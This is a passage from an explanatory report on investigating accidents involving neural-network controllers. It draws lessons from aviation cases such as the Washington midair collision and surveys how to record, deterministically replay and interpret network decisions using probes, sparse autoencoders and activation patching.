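| North America | 78% | 1.33 |
| Europe | 75% | 1.11 |
| Asia-Pacific | 68% | 0.99 |
| North Asia | 67% | 0.18 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 67% | 1.01 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 60% | 2.02 |
| Africa | 19% | 9.37 |

Africa fits the idea, but a shortage of money and staff could explain both of its figures. The other regions show no clear pattern. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, completes the most investigations and has the second-highest accident rate. This is only weak evidence against the value of reports, because a good report helps airlines everywhere, not just those in the region that produced it. The two columns also use different definitions of region, since investigations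 are grouped by where the accident happened and accident rates by where the airline is registered.

Missing reports make the statistics that airlines use to set priorities less useful. In 2025, 279 of the 394 onboard deaths occurred in accidents that IATA classified as "Other End State", a category for events that fit nowhere else or that IATA does not yet have enough information to classify.

### The Washington collision

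On 29 January 2025, American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport, collided with an Army Black Hawk over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The recorders gave investigators a very good explanation of the last two minutes before the collision. According to the board's analysis, described in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the controller told the helicopter crew that the jet was circling to runway 33, but the word "circling" is missing from the helicopter's voice recording because reception was poor. Later he told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds as he spoke and blocked the important words. Recordings made in the tower could not have shown which of the controller's words the crew heard.

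However, the danger had been visible for years without a crash recorder. A helicopter following Route 4 along the river's east bank at the recommended maximum of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a jet descending to runway 33. The Black Hawk was further west and higher, at about 278 feet. FAA data from January 2018 to February 2025 include 4,067 encounters on Routes 1 and 4 in which a helicopter and an aeroplane came within 1,000 feet of each other, and 348 within 500 feet. Gizmodo reports a separate count of 15,214 close-proximity events near the airport, 85 of them serious, and says that reviewers had considered such events case by case. Homendy told FlightGlobal that these events were indicators that could have revealed a trend.

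People had also warned of the danger. AP reports that the FAA did not move the route or give pilots stronger warnings after a very similar near miss in 2013, and that it refused a regional supervisor's request in 2023 to reduce traffic at the airport. The NTSB's official probable cause included the failure to act on such recommendations, the position of the route, and too much reliance on pilots seeing each other.

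Neglected warnings look obvious in hindsight, but a busy airport produces many warnings. In research that Homendy cites, an estimated 81% to 87% of the conflict alerts that controllers receive were nuisance alerts. Recognizing this hazard, however, did not require picking one alert out of thousands. The FAA's rules required an annual review of each helicopter route chart, and the agency could produce no record of one for Washington. When the NTSB mapped the encounters, it found clusters in several places, including the accident site.

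After the crash, the FAA acted quickly on a recommendation that only required changing a chart. On 11 March 2025, the NTSB published an urgent recommendation to close a stretch of Route 4 whenever runway 33 was in use for landings. Three days later, the FAA removed the stretch from its charts altogether.

Changes to equipment have taken longer. The jet's collision warning system alerted its pilots to nearby traffic about 20 seconds before impact but gave no instruction to climb or descend, because it suppresses those instructions below 900 feet during a descent. The NTSB wants airliners to carry ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast. The agency estimates that a collision warning system using ADS-B In could have first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact.

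Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, reports that by September 2026 the FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In. The NTSB rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its safety recommendations unacceptable, a label it uses when the agency disagrees, offers an inadequate alternative or takes too long. The NTSB is a party to the dispute, but the FAA's defence on ADS-B In is weak. The FAA's head told Reuters that the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from it. A Senate bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House, which then passed its own bill. According to AVweb's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*, lawmakers were still negotiating in November 2026. The article also describes a study that found the FAA had not consistently checked whether its corrective actions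 worked.

### When learning from rare accidents works

The 737 rudder repair succeeded under four conditions:

- Many aircraft shared the design, so a lesson from one applied to thousands.
- The design stayed in service long enough to benefit from a slow repair.
- The failure could recur in recognisable form.
- A regulator could order a repair and check that airlines had made it.

Learned controllers can meet the condition of a shared design better than aircraft do. 737 rudder valves of the same model varied slightly, but two vehicles running the same weights have identical networks, even if their sensors and surroundings differ. A fleet also accumulates operating hours quickly. For example, a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven two hours a day, would operate for 73 million hours a year. A fault that causes one crash per 10 million hours would cause about seven crashes a year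 in that fleet.

The aviation model fits worst on service life. If the company replaces the weights every three months, each version will have about two of these crashes. An investigation that takes a year, the Annex 13 target for a final report, will describe a network that has already been replaced four times. The report may still be useful if the fault came from something that remains after each replacement, such as a gap in the training examples, a badly placed camera or a company's habit of ignoring complaints. Investigators would have to look for such lasting causes, as they did in Washington, where they found faults in route design and oversight that were not specific to any one aircraft.

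Investigators also have a harder time judging whether a learned controller's failure has recurred. A jammed valve looks much the same each time. A network will repeat its mistake if given identical inputs and the same memory, but no two road scenes or landing approaches are identical. If a car fails to brake for a cyclist at dusk, the mistake might depend on the low light, the bicycle, the angle of the road or some combination that no person would think to name. Until investigators know which, they cannot say whether a later crash is the same failure or a new one.

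Fixes to a learned controller are easy to distribute. A company can send new weights to a whole fleet within days, whereas an airline has to take a 737 out of service to replace its rudder system. A regulator can confirm that every vehicle has the update by comparing a digital fingerprint of the installed file with that of the approved one.

That check confirms only that the fix is installed. Replacing a valve does not change the engines or wings, but retraining can change many of a network's weights at once, so a network that now brakes for the cyclist may handle some other situation worse. Engineers can test the new version on recordings of the crash and on large collections of other cases. These tests will catch many such faults, but not those that appear only in situations missing from the collections.

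Showing with 95% confidence that a fault occurs less than once per *N* hours takes roughly 3*N* hours of driving without the fault. For one crash per 10 million hours, that is 30 million hours, which would take the 100,000 cars 150 days. On a three-month update cycle, the company would replace the network before it had finished verifying it.

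## What must be recorded to reproduce a neural network's decision

Engineers can test a retrained network on recordings of a crash only if those recordings contain the inputs the old network received. A large network's activations can amount to hundreds of megabytes per second, which may be too much to record. Investigators can instead recompute them after the crash from the weights and the recorded inputs, provided that the computation gives the same result again.

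### Reproducing a decision and understanding it

Reproducing a decision means running the network again and getting the same output. Explaining why the network turned those inputs into that output is much harder. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) argue that an expert would have serious trouble proving a fault or defect even in the best case for an injured person, where the defendant hands over documentation, training data and logs.

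Reproducing a decision is useful even when investigators cannot explain it. The BEA used reproduction to rule out a computer fault on Air France 447. An investigator can check a network for faults in the same way, by running it on the recorded inputs and comparing the result with the recorded output. A mismatch means that the hardware failed, the vehicle was running different weights, or the recording is incomplete.

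One step of a learned controller can be written as:

(*y*, *m*′) = *F*(*W*, *x*, *m*, *r*)

*W* stands for the weights, *x* for the inputs, *m* for the memory from the previous step and *r* for any random numbers the software uses. The results are the output *y* and the new memory *m*′. *F* computes the activations as intermediate results, so they do not appear in the formula. In the toy altitude network, the second step's inputs and memory are enough to recompute both activations and the command.

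### How much data the activations take up

The data rate for storing every activation is:

*R* = *f* × *n* × *L* × *d* × *b*

The network makes *f* decisions per second and has *L* layers, each with *d* activations of *b* bytes. Some networks split their input into *n* pieces and compute a separate set of activations for each. For the others, *n* is 1.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a small example. Its original logic is a table of scores for possible manoeuvres. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the table takes up over 2 gigabytes, while older certified avionics would need it to be below about 120 megabytes. They trained neural networks to approximate it in 2.4 megabytes. The neural version is still a research design. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report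 in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that aviation has no certification process for such systems, and that the industry expected to publish its first standards for them in 2026.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of ACAS Xu that researchers use most. It has 45 networks, each with five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's relative heading, and both speeds. Each network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system issues the one with the best score.

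Each network has six layers of 50 units between its inputs and outputs, for a total of 300 activations. At 4 bytes each, they take 1,200 bytes per decision. A flight recorder that stores 1,536 bytes per second could hold all of them at one decision per second, using 78% of its capacity, so the objection about size does not hold for a network this small.

The five inputs to an ACAS Xu network are not enough to reproduce its decision, because the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory determine which of the 45 networks runs. In a simulated encounter in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), the advisory changes from clear of conflict to weak left at step 56, so a different network runs from step 57. Without a record of the previous advisory, an investigator replaying step 57 would not know which network to run.

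All seven quantities take 28 bytes. The real system can need more because its sensors are imperfect. Julian and colleagues explain that a filter supplies several weighted estimates of the situation, and that the system adds up the scores for all of them. With ten estimates, the activations would take 12,000 bytes per decision and no longer fit on the recorder, but the ten sets of inputs and their weightings would take only about 300 bytes.

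A *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models, produces far more data. It splits its input into pieces called *tokens*, such as parts of words or patches of an image, and each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. Take a transformer with 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers, which makes five decisions per second from 500 tokens each and stores every number in 2 bytes:

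5 × 500 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 655,360,000 bytes per second

Over 25 hours that comes to 59 terabytes. This is a low estimate because it includes only one list per token and layer, and a real layer also computes several intermediate lists.

The inputs are much smaller. If each token is an image patch 14 pixels square, with 3 bytes per pixel, a token takes 588 bytes and the network receives about 1.5 megabytes per second.

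| | ACAS Xu network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Activations per decision | 300 | 65.5 million |
| Activations per second | 1,200 bytes | 655 megabytes |
| Activations in 25 hours | 108 megabytes | 59 terabytes |
| Inputs per second | 28 bytes | 1.5 megabytes |
| Inputs in 25 hours | 2.5 megabytes | 132 gigabytes |

The transformer's inputs would not fit on a present-day flight recorder, which holds 25 hours of data, about 138 megabytes, but an ordinary memory card can store 132 gigabytes. If the tokens were text, at 4 bytes each, the inputs would take up less than 1 gigabyte.

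The manufacturer also has to keep the weights, but only one copy per version, and that copy doesn't have to be on board in crash-protected memory. The 45 ACAS Xu networks take about 2.4 megabytes, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites larger versions of 122 to 218 megabytes. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with the same number of layers and the same width as the transformer above, has about 8 billion weights, or 16 gigabytes at 2 bytes each.

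### The conditions of exact replay

Storing inputs instead of activations works only if exact replay is possible, which depends on six conditions.

| Condition | How it can fail | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Complete inputs, as the network received them | The recorder stores a reading from before filtering, or a compressed copy | The values at the network's own input |
| Identified weights | An update replaces them, or the network goes on learning in service | A fingerprint of the weights in each recording, and an archived copy of every version |
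| Carried-over memory | The recording starts partway through a run | The memory at the start, or all earlier inputs |
| Random numbers | The software uses a seed that nobody stored | The seed and how many numbers the software had drawn |
| Identical arithmetic | A different chip or program adds the same numbers in a different order | The chip model, software versions and settings |
| Timing | The network used an older sensor reading than the recorder's log implies | Which reading went into which decision |

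The recording must match the input the network received, and aviation has already had trouble with this. On Air France 447, the recorder stored the airspeed from the left-hand display, while the pilot flying was looking at the right-hand one. A recorder wired to a car's camera could have the same problem if software crops and brightens the picture before the network receives it. Most video compression also discards detail. One remedy is to compress the picture first and give the network the decompressed copy, so that the recording matches the input. A recorder can also miss inputs by sampling too slowly. The false values on Qantas 72 were brief, and a recorder that stored one reading per second could have missed a spike that the computers acted on.

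The second condition often fails because companies replace their networks. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, point out that a provider may update or retire a model between an incident and the investigation. They call for *model version attestation*, a verifiable, timestamped link between a system's behaviour and the exact version and settings that produced it. A 32-byte fingerprint would identify the weights. If a network keeps learning in service, its weights are part of its state, so the recorder also has to store each change to them or enough data to recompute it.

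The record must include the network's weights, because a network can depart from the behavior described in its design documents. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks with the table they approximate. The networks gave the same advisory as the table in 92% to 99% of the states where the table's advisory is clear of conflict, but in only 57% to 70% of those where it is a turn. An investigator who used the table to work out what a network had advised would therefore often be wrong in the situations that matter most.

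The amount of carried-over memory the recorder must store depends on the network's design. ACAS Xu carries over one advisory. A transformer that generates text keeps a *cache* of intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In the transformer above, the cache could take half a megabyte per token, but it can be rebuilt from the tokens. Other networks compress all their inputs into a running summary, so the recorder has to store either that summary at regular intervals or every input since the network started.

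Random choices can be reproduced with little trouble if the software records the *seed*, the starting number from which a program generates a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. A language model, for example, typically scores every possible next token, and the software then chooses one partly by chance. The same seed and the same scores always give the same choice. Many controllers, including ACAS Xu, take the option with the best score and need no seed.

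Timing errors are easy to overlook because the logs of pictures and decisions can both be correct but matched wrongly. Suppose a camera delivers a picture every 40 milliseconds and the network starts just before a new one arrives. Matching the logs by the recorder's timestamps may pair that decision with the new picture, although the network used the old one. A car at 30 metres per second travels 1.2 metres between the two pictures. Giving each picture a serial number and storing that number with the decision shows which picture the network used.

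If any condition fails, investigators can't count on finding the activations elsewhere. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the memory of the chip that runs the network as the most volatile evidence, because new work may overwrite it within a single request. They consider recovering it afterwards largely aspirational. In practice, investigators will be able to get activations only by replay.

### Why the order of addition changes the result

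The fifth condition is the least intuitive, because a computer can get different answers to the same sum if it adds the numbers in a different order. Networks mostly use *floating-point numbers*, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so results have to be rounded. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two answers to 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the second 4 is lost in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

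Real formats are binary, and most keep more digits, but the effect is the same. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrated this with a short program that added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and produced 102 different totals. A single activation in a large transformer is the sum of thousands of products.

Thinking Machines Lab found that parallel calculation on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large networks, is usually not the cause of the varying order. Many engineers had blamed it because a GPU does many calculations at once, and the parts may finish in a different order each time. The lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time.

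The usual cause is *batching*, where a server processes requests from several users together. Its software chooses the fastest way to add numbers for that many requests. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers and two processors. With one request, each processor adds two of the numbers, and the software combines the results as (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds each one's numbers from left to right. The same request can therefore produce slightly different results depending on how many others are processed with it.

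A slight difference in scores can change a decision when two options are nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large language model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

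A controller that has a chip to itself and always processes one input at a time would avoid this problem. Investigators could reintroduce it, though, if they save time by running thousands of recorded steps in large batches, because that may change the order of addition. Networks that calculate only in whole numbers are easier to reproduce, because integer sums are the same in any order unless they exceed the largest number the machine can hold.

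### Deterministic inference and its cost

Running a trained network is called *inference*, which is *deterministic* if the same input always gives exactly the same result. Thinking Machines Lab made inference deterministic by rewriting the *kernels*, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 responses about Feynman were then identical. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how LMSYS engineers built the same idea into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

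The fixed order is slower because it cannot suit every batch size. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% fall in throughput when a single request needed a deterministic answer, because the whole batch then had to use the slower kernels. The paper suggests that such slowdowns may explain why companies mostly keep deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

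Zhao and colleagues found a loss of up to 74% with the rewritten kernels and proposed a faster method. They process each prompt separately, then fill every later batch up to a fixed size with dummy entries, so that the ordinary fast kernels always add numbers in the same order. In one measurement, a step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 88.4 with the rewritten kernels and 32.6 with their method. The method wastes computation when only one request is running, because most of the batch is then padding. They tested it on only 32 prompts for each of three models, with at most eight new tokens per prompt, but they also support it with a mathematical argument.

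Batch size is only one of the things that vary. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the ordinary and deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another common program. They compared pairs of runs that should have given the same scores and counted how many matched to the last bit. These are their results for Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, including those for Vosti, the program they built.

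| What varied between the runs | vLLM, ordinary | vLLM, batch-invariant | SGLang, deterministic | Vosti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other requests in the batch | 70 of 296 | 242 of 296 | 256 of 296 | 296 of 296 |
| How the software divided a long prompt | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 70 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Reading a text at once or generating it token by token | 5 of 384 | 192 of 384 | 3 of 384 | 384 of 384 |
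| Using the cache or recomputing it | 3 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic set-ups tested matched every time, so a mode that works for one network can fail for another. The third row matters most for investigators because the fastest way to replay a recorded text is to feed it in all at once, whereas the original system generated it token by token.

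Vosti's outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Qin and colleagues also wrote a machine-checked proof that they must match, which is stronger evidence than any number of tests, although the proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly. Vosti generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but was slower than either program's ordinary mode. It runs on only one GPU so far.

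A company could avoid most of the running cost by storing the size and layout of each batch. Zhao and colleagues report that most ordinary kernels give a request the same result in any batch of the same shape, whatever else the batch contains. An investigator could then put the recorded request into a batch of that shape and fill the rest with dummy data. Two common operations don't behave this way, so engineers would have to replace them.

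None of these methods guarantees identical results on a different type of chip or with different software versions, so somebody has to keep a working copy of the original hardware and software for as long as the vehicles are in use. That is much harder than what airlines already do, which is to keep a flight recorder's conversion equations.

### Replaying one step at a time

Investigators who cannot repeat the arithmetic exactly can still stop small errors from growing if they start each step of the replay from the recorded inputs and memory. No error then lasts longer than one step. If they instead let the network continue from its own results, any error carries over into the next step.

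The toy altitude network multiplies its memory by 0.5 at each step, so an error in the memory halves every time and soon disappears. If training had set that weight to 1.5, the error would grow by half at each step, and an initial error of 0.001 would reach about 3.3 after 20 steps (0.001 × 1.5²⁰). If the recorder had stored the memory at every step, the investigator could restore the correct value each time. For a network with a very large memory, storing it every ten seconds would let errors grow for at most ten seconds before they were corrected.

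Language models provide good evidence that a replay is more accurate when each step starts from the recording instead of the replay's own earlier output. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) gave a second copy of a model the same seed and the text that the first had generated. At each position, the second copy chose the next token based on the recorded text up to that point. Its choice matched the recorded token more than 98% of the time, without any special kernels. If each step matched with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, a replay that continued from its own output would get through 100 steps without a mismatch only about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). A replay that started each step from the recording would reproduce about 98 of the 100 steps.

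The investigator can judge the remaining mismatches more easily by looking at the scores. If rounding can change each score by at most ε, and the best score leads the second best by more than 2ε, rounding cannot have changed the choice. If ε is 0.01, for example, a lead of 0.5 rules out rounding as the cause, but a lead of 0.015 does not. Most decisions in a crash may have a large enough lead to be reproduced on different equipment, but a close one needs the original chip and software.

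Mismatches can also reveal that the recording or the weights are wrong. From 300 tokens of output, Karvonen and colleagues could tell almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly used a version of the model with its weights rounded to 4 bits. When they also had short fingerprints compressed from the activations, two tokens were enough. Earlier fingerprint methods took 5 to 20 bytes per token. At 20 bytes, the transformer with 2,500 tokens per second would add 50 kilobytes per second to its recording, compared with 655 megabytes per second for the activations themselves. An ordinary digital fingerprint would be smaller still, but it changes completely if a single bit differs, so it can't be used to distinguish harmless rounding from the wrong weights.

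In a moving vehicle, errors spread through the outside world as well as through the network's memory. In the ACAS Xu encounter, the weak left turn at step 56 changed the angle to the other aircraft at every later step, until the two were 471 feet apart at step 158. If a replay failed to reproduce that turn and then calculated the aircraft's path from its own outputs, all its later inputs would be wrong. If the replay uses recorded inputs, a mistake at step 56 affects only the output for that step, because the recording already contains what happened next. An investigator who wants to know whether an earlier turn would have kept the aircraft further apart has to simulate the path that follows, as the BEA did for flight 447.

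## Whether a network's activations can explain its decision

Exact replay can give investigators every activation behind a decision, which is 65.5 million numbers for the large transformer in the earlier example. A flight data recorder stores a few thousand at most, but investigators know what each one represents. Researchers can partly interpret activations, and on robots and driving systems their methods can now detect many failures but are much less reliable at explaining them.

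### What makes a flight parameter evidence

Investigators can rely on a flight parameter because engineers fixed its meaning before the flight and can calibrate it. A technician calibrates an altimeter, for example, by applying a known air pressure and comparing the reading with the correct height. The laws of physics also relate each parameter to others, so investigators can often spot a false value. If the recorded airspeed falls by 200 knots in five seconds but the accelerometers don't show the deceleration of about 2 g that this would require, the airspeed reading is wrong.

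A single activation usually has none of these properties. Training does not assign it a meaning, so there is no correct value to compare it with, and even its size is arbitrary. In the toy altitude network, the activation a₁ was max(0, 0.5*e* − *v* + 0.5*m*), and the output multiplied it by 2. If we multiply the weights on *e* and *v* by ten and reduce the 2 to 0.2, a₁ and the memory copied from it become ten times as large at every step, but the commands to the aeroplane stay the same. A value of 10 in one network can therefore mean the same as a value of 1 in another.

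Only the network's own equations connect its activations. These equations also hold when the network misclassifies a shadow as a lorry, so consistent activations show only that the computer did the calculations correctly.

### One activation, many meanings

A layer of a network can represent more things than it has activations. Each activation then helps represent many things, and each thing is spread over many activations, an arrangement called *superposition*. For example, suppose a layer of a driving network has just two activations, h₁ and h₂, and the network represents a vehicle ahead by adding (1, 0) to the pair, a red light by adding (−0.5, 0.87) and a cyclist by adding (−0.5, −0.87).

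| Scene | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead, at half strength | 0.5 | 0 |
| Vehicle ahead and red light | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Vehicle ahead, red light and cyclist | 0 | 0 |
| Empty road | 0 | 0 |

An investigator who reads only h₁ cannot tell the first two scenes apart. Reading both numbers distinguishes them, but the last two scenes still look identical. The arrangement works only if the network rarely has to represent many things at once.

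*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a single activation or neuron has a meaning that a person can name. It studied three *vision-language-action models*, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. In one model, OpenVLA, no single activation or neuron reliably matched any concept on the paper's list. The other two models have a separate part that generates movements, and some single activations in that part matched a direction of motion. An activation close to the output may therefore be readable on its own, but one that represents the scene usually isn't.

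Researchers have several ways around this problem, and they support different kinds of conclusion.

| Method | What the investigator does | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a simple classifier to read a quantity from the activations | Correlation: the information is there |
| Sparse autoencoder | Splits the activations into features and names them by when they are active | Correlation: the feature is active when the named thing is present |
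| Steering or switching off a feature | Changes one feature's strength and reruns the network | Causation: the feature can change the output |
| Activation patching | Copies in activations from another run and reruns the network | Causation: those activations carry something that changes the output |

### Probes

A probe is usually a single formula:

*p* = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*)

The *h*s are the network's activations, and σ converts the total into a probability. Researchers leave the network unchanged and adjust only the probe's multipliers *w* and constant *b*, using examples with known answers. They keep the probe simple because a powerful one could compute the answer itself even if the network had not.

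In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied networks that had learned to drive by imitating recorded drivers or by trial and error in a simulator. They trained probes on the networks' activations to predict which of 64 squares around the car another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. For comparison, they also trained probes on the networks' raw inputs, which were descriptions of the traffic and the road, not camera pictures. The activations gave better predictions than the inputs, so the networks had learned something about where other vehicles were going, but most of the gain came from easy cases such as driving straight.

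In near-collisions, information about the dangerous vehicle appeared in the activations too late. This finding would help an accident investigator distinguish a car that did not detect the other vehicle in time from one that detected it but responded badly. Jeon and colleagues then altered the activations to correct the mistaken prediction, and the car's planned path became safer. But they used another probe to read the plan from the activations, so this is better evidence about the network's internal plan than about how the car would have driven.

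A probe that reads information from a network's activations cannot, by itself, show that the network used that information. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran robot networks with correct, empty, negated and otherwise altered instructions. Probes could identify the type of instruction from the activations with over 99% accuracy. Yet one of the networks, π0.5, did the task in 29 of 30 runs when the instruction told it not to. An investigator with only the probe result could easily conclude that the robot had obeyed the instruction.

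The networks did use language in some cases. On a set of tasks where the scene does not reveal the goal, π0.5 succeeded 92.6% of the time with the correct instruction and 5.8% with an empty one. A probe can therefore give the same result whether the instruction determines the network's behavior or has no effect on it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder looks for the network's own units of meaning without being given a list. It is a second, small network that turns the activations *x* into a longer list of numbers *f*, called *features*, and then rebuilds the activations from them:

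- *f* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*)
- *x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*u*₁ + *f*₂*u*₂ + …

Each *u* is a fixed pattern of activations that belongs to one feature, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *c* and the patterns to make this sum small:

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term grows as the reconstruction gets worse. The second grows with the total strength of the features, so the autoencoder does best when it reconstructs each set of activations from a few features and leaves the rest at zero. In the two-activation example, it would ideally learn the patterns for vehicle, red light and cyclist, and then turn (0.5, 0.87) into "vehicle 1, red light 1, cyclist 0". It could not identify the scene with all three, because that scene produces the same activations as an empty road.

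The features still come without names, so Ahmed and colleagues wrote a list of concepts in advance, such as "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper closing next", and matched features to them. They accepted a name only if, in runs not used to choose it, the concept was true at least 90% of the times the feature was active.

Naming the features in a network's activations could help investigators explain a failure. For example, if a robot's gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer cannot tell whether the network misjudged the bowl's position or started closing the gripper too early. If the "closing next" feature was active and the "near the bowl" feature was not, closing too early is the better explanation.

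The features were very good at detecting failures but much worse at explaining them. In simulation, a monitor that used only the named features caught 99% of π0.5's failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs. A monitor that used all the activations caught 95%, with false alarms in 6%. To explain failures, a language model turned the record of active features into a written diagnosis. The diagnosis gave the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases in simulation. In a real-robot test of placing a pot and lid on a stove, it was right for three of the eight failures that could be scored. A simple mechanical rule did about as well in simulation, so better writing would not have helped. The list of concepts was too short to tell the failures apart.

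Ahmed and colleagues also forced single features to a high value to see whether the arm's movement matched the feature's name. On OpenVLA it did for 12 of 14 motion concepts, with the share of steps in the named direction rising from at most 25% to at least 92%. On π0.5 the arm moved along the right axis but in the opposite direction. Forcing one feature cut movement in its named direction from 36% of steps to 6%, compared with 48% when random features were forced. The feature clearly affected the movement, but an investigator who relied on its name would have predicted the opposite effect.

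There is less evidence about driving networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a network that plans a car's path from one camera. Groups of features indicated whether the route went left, right or straight with 98.3% accuracy. The route is one of the network's inputs, so the autoencoder had recovered information the researchers had supplied.

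In a harder test, Gagvani and colleagues edited pictures to turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians, and noted which features changed. Then they raised those features by hand to see whether the planned path involved more braking. The effect had the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the picture and its effect on braking was 0.172, which means that one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. They describe the two as consistently aligned, which overstates such a weak correlation. The network also never drove during these tests, so it is unknown how the changes would affect its driving on the road.

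*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) reports a stronger result from a planner that scores possible paths separately for collisions, traffic lights, progress and other criteria. One feature that responded to a car ahead also influenced the traffic-light score, probably because cars in the training data often queue at lights. This shortcut could fail at a red light on an empty road, so a safety investigator would want to know about it beforehand. Switching off three other features raised the planner's overall driving score from 0.496 to 0.593. The planner then kept to the road better and risked fewer collisions, but made less progress.

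The fairer comparison is with the original planner, which scored 0.524, because inserting the autoencoder had made the driving slightly worse. An autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly, and what it loses can matter a great deal. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's activations with a reconstruction that averaged over 50 parts of the planned movement. It preserved more than 95% of the variation in the averaged activations, yet the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging had blurred the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. Rebuilding each part separately avoided most of the drop.

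Investigators should be careful about treating a feature like a flight parameter, for two further reasons. When Ahmed and colleagues trained the autoencoder twice from different random starting points, the two versions shared only 81% to 83% of their named features. Two laboratories examining the same crash could therefore work from somewhat different lists of features. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried, depending on the network. Several features can carry the same information, so even if switching off a "cyclist" feature doesn't change the output, the cyclist may still have influenced the decision.

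### Activation patching

Patching tests causes directly, and the toy altitude network is small enough to patch by hand. The network commanded 2° at the first step and 3° at the second, although the sensor readings were the same. If we replace the memory at the second step with its value from the first, which was 0, and run the network again, the command drops to 2°. The memory therefore accounts for the extra degree.

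On a large network an investigator would go through the same steps with many more numbers:

1. Replay the decision and check that the output matches the recording.
2. Run the network on a comparison case, such as the same road in daylight, and keep the activations.
3. Replay the original decision, overwriting some of its activations with those from the comparison.
4. See whether the output changes, and repeat with random numbers of similar size as a control.

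Grant and colleagues found strong causal evidence by doing this over entire robot runs. They stored activations while a robot did one task, then inserted them while it faced a different scene with a different instruction. π0.5 followed the movements of the inserted task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated runs. On a physical arm, it switched to the inserted task in 26 of 26 attempts for one pair of tasks and 18 of 26 with the tasks swapped. Without the insertion, or with random numbers instead, it switched tasks in one of 97 attempts.

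Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position when they stored the activations. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the old position and either closed on nothing or picked up whatever was there. The inserted activations evidently specified a location rather than an object. Grant and colleagues think this explains why such robots often fail when someone shifts an object slightly. But the same arm did go to the moved object when no activations were inserted, so the network can update the location from its cameras, and the explanation is less complete than they suggest.

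The method also gave weaker results on other designs. SmolVLA followed the inserted task 52.1% of the time. GR00T N1.5 did so 57.0% of the time when judged by its commanded actions, but only 6.7% when judged by the speed and direction of the arm. Because Grant and colleagues overwrote whole layers, they learned where the information was but not what any single number meant. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to treat internal techniques such as activation probing as indicators, not automatic proof of cause, because in large models the results are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce.

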